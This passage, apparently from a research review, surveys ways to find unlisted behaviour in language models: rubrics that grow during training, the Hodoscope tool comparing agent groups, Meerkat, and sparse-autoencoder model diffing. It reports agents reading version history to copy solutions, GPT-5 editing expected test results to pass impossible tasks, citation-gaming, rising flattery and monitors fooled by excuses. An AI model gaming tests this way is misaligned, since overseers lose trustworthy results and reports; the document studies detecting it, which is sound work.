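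Neither method supplies a quality that the rubric never mentioned. Xia and colleagues' second method tries to supply such qualities by adding the score of a model trained on general human preferences. It first removes the part of that score that the rubric's qualities already predict, to avoid rewarding them twice. They report better results than from using either reward alone or simply adding the two. The risk is that general human preferences partly favour flattery, the fault behind OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training starts, so it can't respond to habits that the model picks up during training.

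### Rubrics that grow during training

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that changing the reward at intervals can prevent the damage. In their third theorem, small improvements in the reward also improve true utility if the reward counts the J most sensitive attributes. These are the attributes where a little more would add the most utility relative to the resources it uses.

In the toy case, a model with 1 unit of thoroughness and 9 of fact-checking gains about three times as much from another unit of thoroughness as from another unit of fact-checking. Scoring only thoroughness is therefore safe until the two are equal, when the developer has to stop training or change the rubric.

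The theorem assumes that the optimiser lowers an unscored attribute only when this helps a scored one. It also assumes that the developer knows the current sensitivities and intervenes often enough to keep up with the changes. Without the first condition, switching the system off immediately is the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss. In practice, developers use another language model to detect what has changed.

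Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, do this at every training step:

1. The current model and a comparison model each write eight answers to a prompt. The comparison model is either the original model or the one from the previous step.
2. A third model, o3-mini, compares the answers in eight pairs. It lists differences that the existing criteria don't cover and turns them into new weighted criteria.
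3. The program merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The judge scores the current model's answers on the old and new criteria together, and the program updates the model.

One example is a question about testing for carbon dioxide, with a criterion that rewards mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that mentions this and adds an irrelevant chemical detail gets the same score as one without the extra detail. Comparing the two answers can produce a new criterion that penalises such padding.

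Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two datasets, one of general prompts and one of expert prompts. The human-written rubrics averaged 10.4 criteria for the general prompts and 18.0 for the expert ones. The table gives win rates on two chat benchmarks after training on the general prompts. The length-controlled rate corrects for judges' tendency to favour longer answers.

| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
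| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Fixed human-written rubric | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| Plus criteria from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| Plus comparisons with the original model | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
| Plus comparisons with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

Adding criteria drawn from comparisons between answers raised the AlpacaEval win rate by up to 8.6 percentage points over the fixed rubric. Criteria that o3-mini wrote from single answers helped much less, so the comparison seems to matter. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy after expert training was 38.1% with the added criteria, compared with 36.2% with the fixed rubric.

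In the length-controlled column, the fixed rubric's 16-point gain disappears, which suggests that the model had mainly learned to write more. With comparisons, the gain over the untrained model shrinks from 24 or 25 points to two or three. Some of the new criteria discourage listing too much, but they evidently didn't remove the incentive to write at length.

Rezaei and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for adding criteria. They assume that true quality is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, some in the rubric and some missing. If g_U is the update that true quality would produce and g_R is the update from the rubric, then

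‖g_U − g_R‖ ≤ G × W

Here W is the total weight of the missing criteria, and G measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. Adding a criterion that belongs in the rubric reduces W and tightens the limit on the error. A tighter limit doesn't guarantee a better model, and a badly chosen criterion can make the update worse. The assumption is also disputable, since *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that summing the right criteria can itself do damage.

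### Keeping the list short

Adding new criteria at every training step would soon make judging expensive. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) limited the size of the rubric in *DR Tulu*, where they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for sources and write long research answers. For most prompts, a model first writes permanent criteria from web search results. During training, it reads a group of answers with their search records and adds positive criteria for new strengths and negative ones for new faults. One fault was copying sources word for word to improve the citation score.

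After the judge scores the group, the program deletes any added criterion on which all the answers scored the same. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps only the top few. Without the evolving criteria, average performance on three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training continued.

Work from 2026 varies who proposes the criteria and when they change:

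- In *EvoRubric* (2026), the model in training proposes its own. It reads eight of its answers, writes four candidate sets of criteria, and keeps at most ten of the new criteria per prompt.
- *EvoRubrics* trains a separate rubric writer alongside the model, and reports better results than with fixed rubrics or earlier changing ones.
- *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) also trains both, and divides the updates between them according to how informative the rewards are.
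- *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) compares answers written with and without the rubric in view, to find out which criteria the model is able to meet.
- *RARE* (2026) replaces criteria that no longer separate the answers and keeps the total number fixed. It also revises shared rubrics periodically, using outputs from many prompts.

Replacing a criterion that every answer meets saves money, but it leaves the quality that criterion measured unprotected. If that quality competes with the new criteria, it can decline again, and the program would have to detect the decline and restore the old criterion.

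### Noticing the difference

All these methods depend on a model recognising what deserves a new criterion. Rezaei and colleagues tell o3-mini to base every criterion on one of the answers it is comparing and not to add criteria from its own knowledge. This keeps the criteria relevant, and comparing two answers is probably easier than working out what a rubric lacks without examples. But if both answers omit the same warning or make the same false claim, the model has no difference to turn into a criterion.

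Comparing current answers with the original model's should reveal habits that have built up slowly, such as the duplicate messages in the Diplomacy training run. But a criterion penalising a habit has to be added before every current answer has it. After that, each answer receives the same penalty, so the criterion gives GRPO no training signal. Shao and colleagues' program would then delete the criterion. Deleting it wouldn't affect that training step, but a developer who read the list of active criteria would no longer see the fault there.

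The model that proposes new criteria may not need to be especially strong. Shao and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, their rubric writer and judge, with Qwen3-8B, the model they started training from. Average performance rose by 4.4 points after 1,000 steps, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models. But they didn't run the same test with a fixed rubric, so it's unclear how much of the 4.4 points came from criteria that Qwen3-8B added during training.

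The proposing model also has to judge which answer is better. In the earlier example, praise rose from 50% to 80% of replies. Out of eight random pairs, about three would have praise only in the current model's answer and about one only in the original's, so a model comparing them would have several chances to detect the difference. But if it judged the praise to be helpful encouragement, it could write a criterion that rewards it, and training would then make the flattery worse.

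## Comparing groups of agents to find behaviour nobody named

A language model that compares two answers can notice a difference and still misjudge which answer is better. Zhong and colleagues' open-source tool Hodoscope shows where one group of agents acts differently from the others, and leaves a person to read a few examples and decide whether the difference is a problem. A group can be one of several models working on the same tasks, or one model's runs under a particular condition.

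The method depends on bad behaviour being more common in some groups than in others. Zhong and colleagues argue that it often is. A strong model may cheat in ways that weaker models never try, and agents can exploit a benchmark's flaw only when they run on that benchmark. The method is an open-ended search, which looks for noteworthy behaviour without anyone having to describe it in advance. The researchers call it unsupervised monitoring.

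### From transcripts to a map

Hodoscope turns a collection of transcripts into a map in six steps:

1. The program splits each transcript into actions. An action is a tool call, which the program keeps together with its result.
2. A language model, GPT-5.2 by default, summarises each action in two short lines: what the agent did and what it was probably trying to achieve. The prompt tells the model to leave out the names of files and libraries, so that searching for a function gets nearly the same summary in any project.
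3. An embedding model converts each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
4. A standard projection method, t-SNE, places every action as a point on a flat map and tries to keep similar actions close together.
5. For each group, the program estimates how densely its points fill each part of the map.
6. From that density, the program subtracts the average density of the other groups.

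With M groups, the density gap for group g at point x is

Δ_g(x) = f_g(x) − (1 / (M − 1)) × Σ f_h(x)

Here f_g(x) is the density of group g at x, and the sum runs over every other group h. If three models have densities of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.04 at x, the first model's gap is 0.30 − (0.02 + 0.04)/2 = 0.27. The map shows positive gaps in red and negative gaps in blue. A reviewer can click on any point to read the summary and the original action.

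For reviewers who prefer a list to a map, the program also ranks each group's actions. It puts the action with the largest gap first, then repeatedly adds the action with the highest score:

score(i) = w(Δ_g(xᵢ)) × min ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

The function w rescales the gap to a weight between 0 and 1. The minimum is the distance from action i to the nearest action j already on the list. Suppose one action has a weight of 1 and is 0.05 from the first pick, so its score is 1 × 0.05 = 0.05. Another action, in a less distinctive area, has a weight of 0.4 and a distance of 1.5, so its score is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 and it comes next. Without the distance term, the reviewer might read many near-copies of one action before seeing anything else.

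Most of the cost comes from the summaries, because every action needs its own call to a language model. Zhong and colleagues paid about $35 for 11,855 actions of around 11,000 characters each. If cost grew in proportion to text length, at four characters per token, mapping a collection the size of the Diplomacy corpus would cost about $340, roughly half the $640 needed for a judge to read the corpus once at the example prices.

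### A flaw in Commit0

Zhong and colleagues tried the tool on three benchmarks for coding agents. Only the test on Commit0 uncovered a flaw that was new.

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Commit0*, introduced a benchmark in which agents are given a real software library with most of its code removed and must rewrite it from a specification and a set of tests. OpenHands, which develops coding agents, uses Commit0 in its published comparison of models. Neubig (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*, explains that the agents' copies of the libraries still contained the full version history, so an agent could look up the original code and copy it.

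The researchers compared the 15 models they had transcripts for. A cluster of commands that read the version history stood out on the map for MiniMax-M2.5. OpenHands then removed the history from the copies and ran the benchmark again.

| Model | Old score | New score | Tasks solved, of 16 | Run time in seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 8 → 3 | 376 → 1,404 |
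| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 4 → 2 | 826 → 2,947 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 10 → 8 | 838 → 1,079 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 5 → 3 | 1,411 → 1,033 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 3 → 1 | 2,314 → 2,921 |

The percentages make these changes look more precise than they are. The small version of Commit0 has only 16 libraries, and every score in the table is a multiple of one sixteenth. MiniMax-M2.5 lost five tasks and the other models lost two each. An agent's score can easily change by two tasks when it runs the same 16 again. It is less likely that all five models fell by chance, but Zhong and colleagues list only the models they consider affected.

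For MiniMax-M2.5, the transcripts and run times support the explanation. About 17% of its actions (163 of 940) matched the researchers' rule for exploiting the version history, and it took almost four times as long once the history was gone. MiniMax-M2.1 also slowed down a lot. Neubig takes the other models' smaller falls as a sign that they used the history to some degree too. That may be right, but DeepSeek's model finished faster after the fix, whereas losing a shortcut should slow a model down.

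### Two flaws that people already knew about

The test on SWE-bench used the iQuest-Coder-V1 runs in which agents could find the official fixes in the version history. Zhong and colleagues compared iQuest's 4,006 actions with 7,853 actions by four other models. Only 79 of iQuest's actions (2.0%) involved `git log`, but they formed a cluster that a reviewer could spot within minutes. A judge shown a single example of this kind of action had called it routine.

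On ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass only by cheating, the researchers compared 26,375 GPT-5 actions on impossible tasks with 6,966 of its actions on the original, solvable ones. Several kinds of cheating appeared as separate clusters. In some, GPT-5 changed the results that the tests expected. In others, it added special cases to the code, or variables that tracked earlier calls so that contradictory tests would pass. A judge's single suspicion score would not have separated these. The researchers had to read 12 actions to find them all, the most in any of their three experiments, none of which took more than ten minutes of reading.

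These two tests are weaker evidence of discovery than the one on Commit0, because Zhong and Raghunathan had helped create ImpossibleBench and knew what cheating looked like there. Even the Commit0 flaw was already known from another benchmark, since users had reported agents reading the version history on SWE-bench in 2025. The results show that a person can use the map to quickly find a known kind of cheating where nobody expected it. It is less clear from them whether a reviewer would recognise a kind that nobody had seen before.

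### How many actions a reviewer has to read

Zhong and colleagues measured the saving by recording the rank of the first confirmed bad action on the reading list. They also removed parts of the method in turn to see which mattered. The table gives average ranks over ten runs, each with a random half of the actions.

| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
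| No comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| No use of density at all | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| No summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Weaker models for summaries and embeddings | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN, a standard clustering method | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

A reviewer following the list reaches a bad action 6 to 23 times sooner than one reading in random order. A summariser and an embedding model from 2024 did about as well as the newer ones, so the result doesn't depend on expensive models. HDBSCAN did worse on every benchmark even though the researchers used the correct answers to choose its settings.

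The comparison between groups, the main idea behind the tool, made a clear difference only on ImpossibleBench, and the size of the benefit there is uncertain because the average of 62 has a standard deviation of 72. On Commit0, the first hit stayed at rank 1 without the comparison, probably because MiniMax-M2.5 read the history so often that these actions formed one of its densest clusters anyway. The comparison did raise the average number of bad actions in the first 20 on Commit0 from 3.7 to 5.6. On SWE-bench, the difference between ranks 3 and 4 is within the variation between runs.

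ImpossibleBench also offered an unusually good comparison group, the same model working on similar tasks without being forced to cheat. A developer looking at real traffic will rarely have a control group like that.

The ranks for random order depend almost entirely on how common the bad actions are. If bad actions make up a share p of the total, someone reading at random needs to read about 1/p actions to reach one. The shares in the three tests were 17.3%, 1.1% and 3.3%, so a random reader would need about 6, 91 and 30 actions. Reading six of MiniMax-M2.5's actions at random would therefore probably have revealed the flaw in Commit0. Reducing the amount of reading matters more for rarer behaviour, but the researchers warn that behaviour found in only one or a few transcripts may not form a visible cluster. None of the three tests involved behaviour that made up less than 1% of actions.

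The ranks are also based on the assumption that the reviewer knows which group to read. Someone checking all 15 models on Commit0 would have to open 15 lists, although reading one action from each would take very little time. A more serious assumption is that the reviewer recognises the first bad action on sight. The first 20 actions contained an average of only 1.2 confirmed cases on ImpossibleBench and 1.3 on SWE-bench, so a reviewer who missed one might have to read many more actions to find another.

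The evaluation used a fixed rule to label actions as bad, and the rule could miss bad actions or count harmless ones. On ImpossibleBench it counted only edits to test files, so a reviewer might recognise another kind of cheating earlier in the list. On SWE-bench it counted all 132 `git log` and `git show` commands, but some may have been ordinary debugging, which would make the reported rank too favourable.

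### Passing a discovery on to a judge

Once a person finds a new kind of cheating, a developer can describe it to a judge, which can then check every transcript for it. Zhong and colleagues tested this on ImpossibleBench with the six examples of cheating they had taken from the map. They measured how the examples changed each judge's AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

| Judge | AUC without examples | AUC with six examples |
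| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no reasoning | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 0.967 | 0.926 |

The examples raised the weakest judge's AUC by 6.5 points, did almost nothing for GPT-5.4-nano and made the strongest judge worse. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5.4-nano would have gained 28.6 points without any examples, so a developer who can afford the better judge should switch to it before trying examples. The examples also came from the benchmark used to test the judges, so the gain could be smaller on other tasks.

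Developers can act on a discovery without adding it to a judge's prompt. On Commit0, OpenHands fixed the flaw by copying each project without its history. Where developers can't remove the history, ordinary software can search transcripts for the commands that read it, at almost no cost.

### Choosing what to compare

Comparing groups cannot reveal a habit that they all share equally, however harmful it is, because there is no density gap. Behaviour shared by only some groups is easier to find because some gap remains. If MiniMax-M2.5 and four of the other 14 models had read the version history equally often, the gap would have been 1 − 4/14, or 71%, of what it would have been if only MiniMax-M2.5 had read it. Something like this probably happened on Commit0, since *Hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision*, a post by the tool's creators, reports that Claude Opus also copied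 code from the history. Without a comparison group, the tool can only rank actions by how dense and how far apart they are, which worked well on two of the benchmarks and poorly on ImpossibleBench.

The groups should also have worked on similar tasks. *Taxi* (2026) studies agents that decide whether a security warning points to a real vulnerability. It counts how often each kind of step occurs in a run and compares the counts using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same mix of steps. Two different models investigating the same warning scored 0.58 on average. One model investigating two different warnings scored 0.29, barely more than the 0.23 for unrelated runs. A developer who compared this month's traffic with last month's might therefore mostly learn that users had asked for different things.

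Differences in judgement may not appear in an agent's actions. In *Taxi*, pairs of models that reached opposite verdicts on a warning were only 0.022 less similar in their behaviour than pairs that agreed. In one case, Claude and DeepSeek read the same three files in the same order and made the same search. A map of tool calls would place these two runs at almost the same point, even though one model reported a vulnerability and the other a false positive.

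Unusual behaviour is often harmless too. In most of the runs that *Taxi* picked out as least typical of each agent, the agent had correctly dismissed a warning about unused code. This is why Hodoscope leaves the verdict to a person. Its creators add that LLM monitors often accepted an agent's sophisticated excuse for cheating. A human reviewer who doesn't know that the version history contains the answers could also find `git log` routine, as the judge did. But the reviewer would see that one model runs the command far more than the others, which is a reason to ask why.

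### What a summary can hide

Hodoscope still relies on a language model to write the summaries, and the model can get an agent's purpose wrong. This is less dangerous than a mistake in a chain of summaries, because the reviewer can open the original action. But a wrong summary can put the action in a part of the map where no reviewer clicks.

Even an accurate summary can leave out the detail that matters. For the coding agent that switched off error logging, a summary that follows the instructions might read "edited a configuration file, for changing a setting", which would make the action look like thousands of harmless edits. The instruction to drop project details helps on average, as the SWE-bench result without summaries shows, but it makes distinctive types of action easier to find than actions that are harmful because of their target.

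*AgentSpy* (2026) avoids model-written summaries by recording what the agent's programs do on the computer, including their system calls and network traffic. It represents each run by the commands, files and network hosts involved, and told runs of different tasks apart in 92.2% of comparisons. Among runs that passed all their tests, 18% included unrelated activity and 7% read the grading files. A record like this would contain the name of the logging file, but a developer has to make the record during the run and can't recover it from an old transcript.

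Comparing groups could help with omissions, which judges find hard to notice in a single transcript. If a new model ran the full set of tests much less often than the old one, the part of the map for running tests would turn blue. The reviewer would have to look at the map to see this, because the reading list gives negative gaps the lowest weights. Zhong and colleagues didn't test this use.

### Letting a model describe the differences

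Other researchers have a language model describe the differences between transcripts. *AgentHabit* (2026) gives a model several transcripts of the same task and asks it to describe how they differ and write a procedure for classifying new ones. The model is told not to say which way of working is better. It is also told to leave out distinctions that apply to only one transcript, so the method is better suited to finding regular habits than a single disaster.

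*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) uses a fixed list of behaviour types instead. It applied 2,289 labels, each backed by a quotation, to 32 runs of one coding agent, 16 of which succeeded. A fixed list makes runs easy to compare, but like a rubric, it misses differences between behaviours that share a label.

*Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues, 2026) presents Meerkat, a system that groups similar transcripts and then has an agent search the groups for a violation that a person has described in words. Unlike Hodoscope, it requires someone to know roughly what to look for, but it can combine evidence from several transcripts. On ImpossibleBench it did consistently somewhat better than a judge that read each transcript alone. An agent that searched the same transcripts without the clusters often failed.

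Meerkat also found problems in published results. The top entry on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for agents that work through a command line, had a reported pass rate of 81.8%. Stein and colleagues found that its developers had supplied the agent with correct answers in instruction files. When they replaced the results of runs that mentioned those files with results from the next-best entry using the same model, the pass rate fell to 71.7%, enough to drop the entry from first place to fourteenth. On CyBench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, Meerkat found nearly four times as many cases of agents cheating as earlier audits had.

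### Comparing two versions of a chat model

Chat answers contain few tool calls, so comparing chat models means comparing their text. *BehaviorBox* (2025) does this at roughly the level of single words, looking for groups of words in context that one model predicts better than another. A developer who wants to know whether a new version has become more sycophantic needs broader descriptions than these.

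In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested a method for describing how two models differ. Both models answer the same 1,000 real user prompts, and a language model lists the differences between the two answers to each prompt. The method then clusters similar differences, and a language model condenses each cluster into a claim such as "model A uses more tables". The researchers found this about as accurate as the method built on sparse autoencoders described in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

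A language model writes the claims and could hallucinate some of them, so Kempf and colleagues checked them on 500 new prompts. For each prompt, a judge decided whether the claimed behaviour was stronger in one answer, stronger in the other or absent. A claim's frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge saw the behaviour. Its accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the judge found the behaviour stronger in the model that the claim named.

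A claim can score high on accuracy but low on frequency. The method correctly found that a version of Qwen-2.5-7B given extra training on risky financial advice gave unethical or dangerous advice. This claim had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of 3.4%, or 17 of the 500 prompts. A developer who looked only at the most frequent differences could have missed it. The difference in answer length was more obvious, with an average of 68 tokens compared with 496 for the original model.

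The method also worked on a real update. It found several undocumented changes between the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a later preview, including heavier use of tables. A simple text search confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. A rise in praise from 50% to 80% of replies would be a larger change, so such a comparison might have drawn attention to a problem like the one in the GPT-4o update, though someone would still have had to decide that the extra praise was a fault.

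In another test, Kempf and colleagues used a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to assume that the user was a woman, and both methods failed to find this assumption. They reported that the model's answers were shorter and less detailed, which was true but only a side effect of the training. The model had never stated the assumption in its answers. Few of the prompts called for it, and even on those the assumption appeared rarely and inconsistently. More suitable prompts might have brought it out, and the researchers think that someone with access to the model's internal activations could plausibly have found it.

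## Sparse autoencoders as a source of concepts nobody listed

When a language model compares answers, it reports only the differences it puts into words. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead scores every text on tens of thousands of concepts, and a developer can look for concepts whose scores differ between two models' answers. The SAE learns these concepts from data, so nobody has to list them first.

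### How an SAE works

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces an activation, x, which is a list of thousands of numbers. Single numbers in the list are hard to interpret, because each one tends to respond to many unrelated concepts. An SAE is a small neural network that rewrites the activation as a much longer list, a, in which nearly every entry is zero:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

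W_enc and b_enc are learned weights, and σ is a simple function that turns negative values into zero. The SAE then tries to rebuild the original activation from the longer list:

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights to keep this loss low:

L = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ Σ|aᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the size of the entries in a. If λ is 0.1, an encoding with an error of 0.5 and entries that sum to 2 has a loss of 0.7. A more accurate encoding with an error of 0.3 and entries that sum to 6 has a loss of 0.9, so training favours the first encoding. Some SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the K largest entries.

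*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) explains why sparsity helps. A large collection of text may cover a huge number of concepts, but a single sentence usually contains only a few. An SAE that can use only a few entries at a time therefore tends to give each entry, or feature, one meaning. Early SAEs had features for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers.

The loss doesn't contain any labels for the features, so a language model usually reads about ten phrases that activate a feature and ten that don't, then writes a short label such as "mentions of dogs".

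### Using one model to read another's text

Researchers mostly used SAEs to study the model that had produced the activations. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* used one to study text. A "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, reads text from any source, and an SAE from the company Goodfire converts the reader's activations into 65,536 features, of which 61,521 have labels. The program keeps each feature's highest value on any token, so each text becomes one row of 65,536 numbers. This works even if the text was written by a model whose activations only its developer can see.

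Features can capture what a text does as well as its topic. When the researchers searched for "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary embedding model returned a text about loops, while the SAE returned one that kept repeating "de la peur et". Detecting this fault automatically is useful because one of the judges in DeShong and colleagues' study gave broken, repetitive answers almost full marks for relevance.

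### Comparing models by subtracting frequencies

To find what sets one model apart from several others, the researchers went through five steps:

1. Every model answers the same 1,000 chat prompts, and the reader and SAE score the answers.
2. For each feature, the program calculates the share of each model's answers that activate it. From the target model's share, it subtracts the highest share among the other models.
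3. A language model writes new labels for the 200 features with the largest differences, leaving out any below 3 percentage points.
4. A language model condenses these features into at most ten hypotheses about the target.
5. An LLM judge checks every answer for each hypothesis, and the program compares the resulting frequencies.

Suppose a feature is active in 60% of the target's answers and in 35% and 20% of two other models' answers. Subtracting the highest share among the other models gives a difference of 60 − 35 = 25 points, while Hodoscope's rule of subtracting the average would give 32.5. Subtracting the highest share is better at isolating what is unique to one model, but it misses a fault that even one other model shows equally often, because the difference is then zero.

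In a comparison of ten frontier models from 2025, Grok-4 asked for more context or details most often. Its rate was 45.6 percentage points higher than that of GPT-5, which ranked second. One riddle described eggs in a carton and then asked how many had left the basket. Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle never mentioned a basket, and gave answers for several possible readings. A rubric that only checked for the right answer would not have recorded this habit.

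A stranger result was that answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, contained malformed characters 35.4 points more often than those of any other model. Few people would think to put that in a rubric. The cause may have been a fault in how the researchers stored the text, but a developer would want to know about that too.

The researchers also tried two methods without an SAE. In both, a language model listed differences prompt by prompt, then either summarised the list or named clusters of similar differences. The table shows the Grok-4 differences that passed the judge's check.

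| Method | Differences confirmed | Average size | Largest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE | 4 | 32.9 points | 46.3 points |
| Language model, summarised | 3 | 10.7 points | 17.7 points |
| Language model, clustered | 5 | 14.7 points | 46.1 points |

The SAE found larger differences on average, but the clustering method found nearly the same top result, Grok-4's habit of ending with an invitation to continue. The clustering method's average is lower because it also reported three differences of less than 5 points. But both the clustering and summarising methods missed the malformed characters in GPT-OSS-120B's answers.

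The SAE did best when the researchers compared one model with many. More of its hypotheses passed the judge's check than the language model's, and together they covered more of the target's distinctive answers. With only two sets of answers, the two methods' hypotheses passed about equally often, and the SAE's coverage was similar or slightly worse. Kempf and colleagues also found the two approaches about equally accurate on pairs of models. On a test with known answers, where the difference was a film's genre, asking GPT-5 scored 0.90 out of 1 and the SAE scored 0.75.

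The two approaches also describe differences at different levels of abstraction. For the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Kempf and colleagues' language model reported more tables, while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, which make up tables in plain text. For the model trained on risky financial advice, the language model reported dangerous advice, while the SAE method reported more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encouraged harmful actions. A busy reviewer could easily overlook the second description. However, only the SAE method explicitly reported that the Gemini preview used more mathematical notation, which a text search confirmed.

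The SAE method also failed to report that the financial model's answers had become much shorter. Length can also distort the feature counts. If a feature fires by chance on one token in a thousand, it will appear in about 39% of answers at the original average of 496 tokens but only 7% at the new average of 68, a gap of 32 points due to length alone. The judge's check should remove many such false differences, but they could still displace real ones from the top 200.

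Even a confirmed difference can be misread. When the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Flash in a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) that it was being evaluated, it gave structured, step-by-step analyses of coding problems 22.3 points more often than with no system prompt. When they told it that it was in real use, the increase was 18.2 points. Much of the effect may therefore come from having a system prompt at all, rather than from being told about an evaluation.

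### What the lower cost includes

The researchers report that the language-model methods cost 2 to 8 times as much as the SAE. These ratios come from counts of tokens:

| Comparison | SAE | Language model, summarised | Language model, clustered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model against many | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| LLaVA-Next against Vicuna-7B | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
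| With and without a system prompt | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

The SAE saves the most tokens in the first row, because the reader processes each answer once and the program can reuse the scores in every later comparison. The language-model methods have to reread the answers each time. In the other two rows, the SAE uses roughly half as many tokens as those methods.

The counts include writing new labels for the top features. Tokens read by Llama and Gemini count equally, although their prices may differ. The counts cover only generating the hypotheses and exclude training the SAE, which Goodfire had already done.

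Checking the hypotheses could take more tokens than generating them. In the first row, Llama read 2.4 million of the SAE method's 3.5 million tokens. If a judge had to reread those 2.4 million tokens for each of ten hypotheses, the check would add 24 million tokens to every method. The SAE method would then use 27.5 million tokens and the others 49 to 52 million, reducing its advantage to less than twofold.

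### Planted correlations

Some unlisted behaviour consists of two ordinary things that keep occurring together. A model might become rude only when a user mentions a certain religion, for instance. To find such pairs, the researchers computed the normalised pointwise mutual information of features i and j:

NPMI(i, j) = ln[P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))] / −ln P(i, j)

P(i) is the share of texts that contain feature i, and P(i, j) is the share that contain both. The NPMI is 1 if the two features always occur together and 0 if they're independent. Suppose 1% of texts are in Croatian, 2% contain emojis, and every Croatian text has emojis. The NPMI is then ln(0.01 / 0.0002) / −ln(0.01), or about 0.85.

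The program keeps pairs with a high NPMI whose labels have little in common. This removes obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

As a test, the researchers added texts with odd combinations of traits to a general collection. Some were in Croatian with many emojis, and some discussed baseball rules in slang. Others gave conservative economic opinions in an academic tone, which added two correlations, one with the politics and one with the style. The SAE recovered all the planted correlations. When a language model was asked for up to ten correlations in a collection of 1,000 texts, it found the planted ones in some orderings of the texts and missed them in others, even at temperature zero, where its output is least random.

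The researchers repeated the test with 10,000 texts, which they gave to the language model in ten batches of 1,000. The table shows the number of batches in which the model reported each correlation.

| Planted correlation | Planted in 0.2% of texts | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Croatian and emojis | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
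| Economics and academic style | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Economics and conservative views | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The comparison somewhat favours the SAE method, because the language model could name only ten correlations per batch while the SAE method returned a whole group of candidate pairs. The researchers then used keywords to pick out the relevant pairs, which they could do because they knew what they had planted. With 61,521 labelled features there are about 1.9 billion possible pairs, so someone who doesn't know the answer may have to read many candidates.

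The method also found a correlation that nobody had planted for the test. In 10,000 examples from the data used to train Tulu-3, an open model, features for maths and lists in the prompt were correlated with a feature for "hope" in the response. The cause was the phrase "I hope it is correct", which appeared in many of the maths answers. Tulu-3 had learned to write this phrase, and sometimes used it in answers to coding problems too, especially if the problem had several parts and a named character. The correlation was not among the 100 that the language model suggested.

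The phrase is harmless and came from a formatting instruction that Tulu-3's developers used to generate the data. But a harmful habit could enter a model the same way, and few developers would think to write a criterion for it.

### What benchmarks leave out

Developers can also use an SAE to look for gaps in their tests. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues ran ten benchmarks through Llama 3.1 8B and its SAE. They measured how strongly each benchmark activated each concept, relative to the average concept. A score of 2 means twice the average, and a score near zero means the concept is missing from the benchmark.

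All ten benchmarks lacked 314 concepts, about 1% of the dictionary. One was "The assistant explaining why it needs more information", which closely resembles the habit that set Grok-4 apart. English Premier League football was among the concepts with the most coverage. A language model also picked out missing concepts that seemed relevant to a benchmark's purpose. For example, nothing in AGIEval, a reasoning benchmark, activated "The need for thorough and objective assessment of evidence".

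Some of these gaps may be less serious than they look, because the method measures only the text of the benchmark's questions. An assistant explaining its own limits, for example, rarely appears in a question but might appear in the answer. The method can also overstate coverage, since a question can mention a concept without testing it.

Bohacek and colleagues also weighted each model's scores by concept. Both models did poorly on concepts opposed to sycophancy, such as politely refusing a request. The researchers hadn't set the method up to look for sycophancy, so this is a small example of finding a known problem without a criterion for it. A developer could check a rubric the same way, by looking for features common in the transcripts but absent from the criteria.

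### Known and unknown concepts

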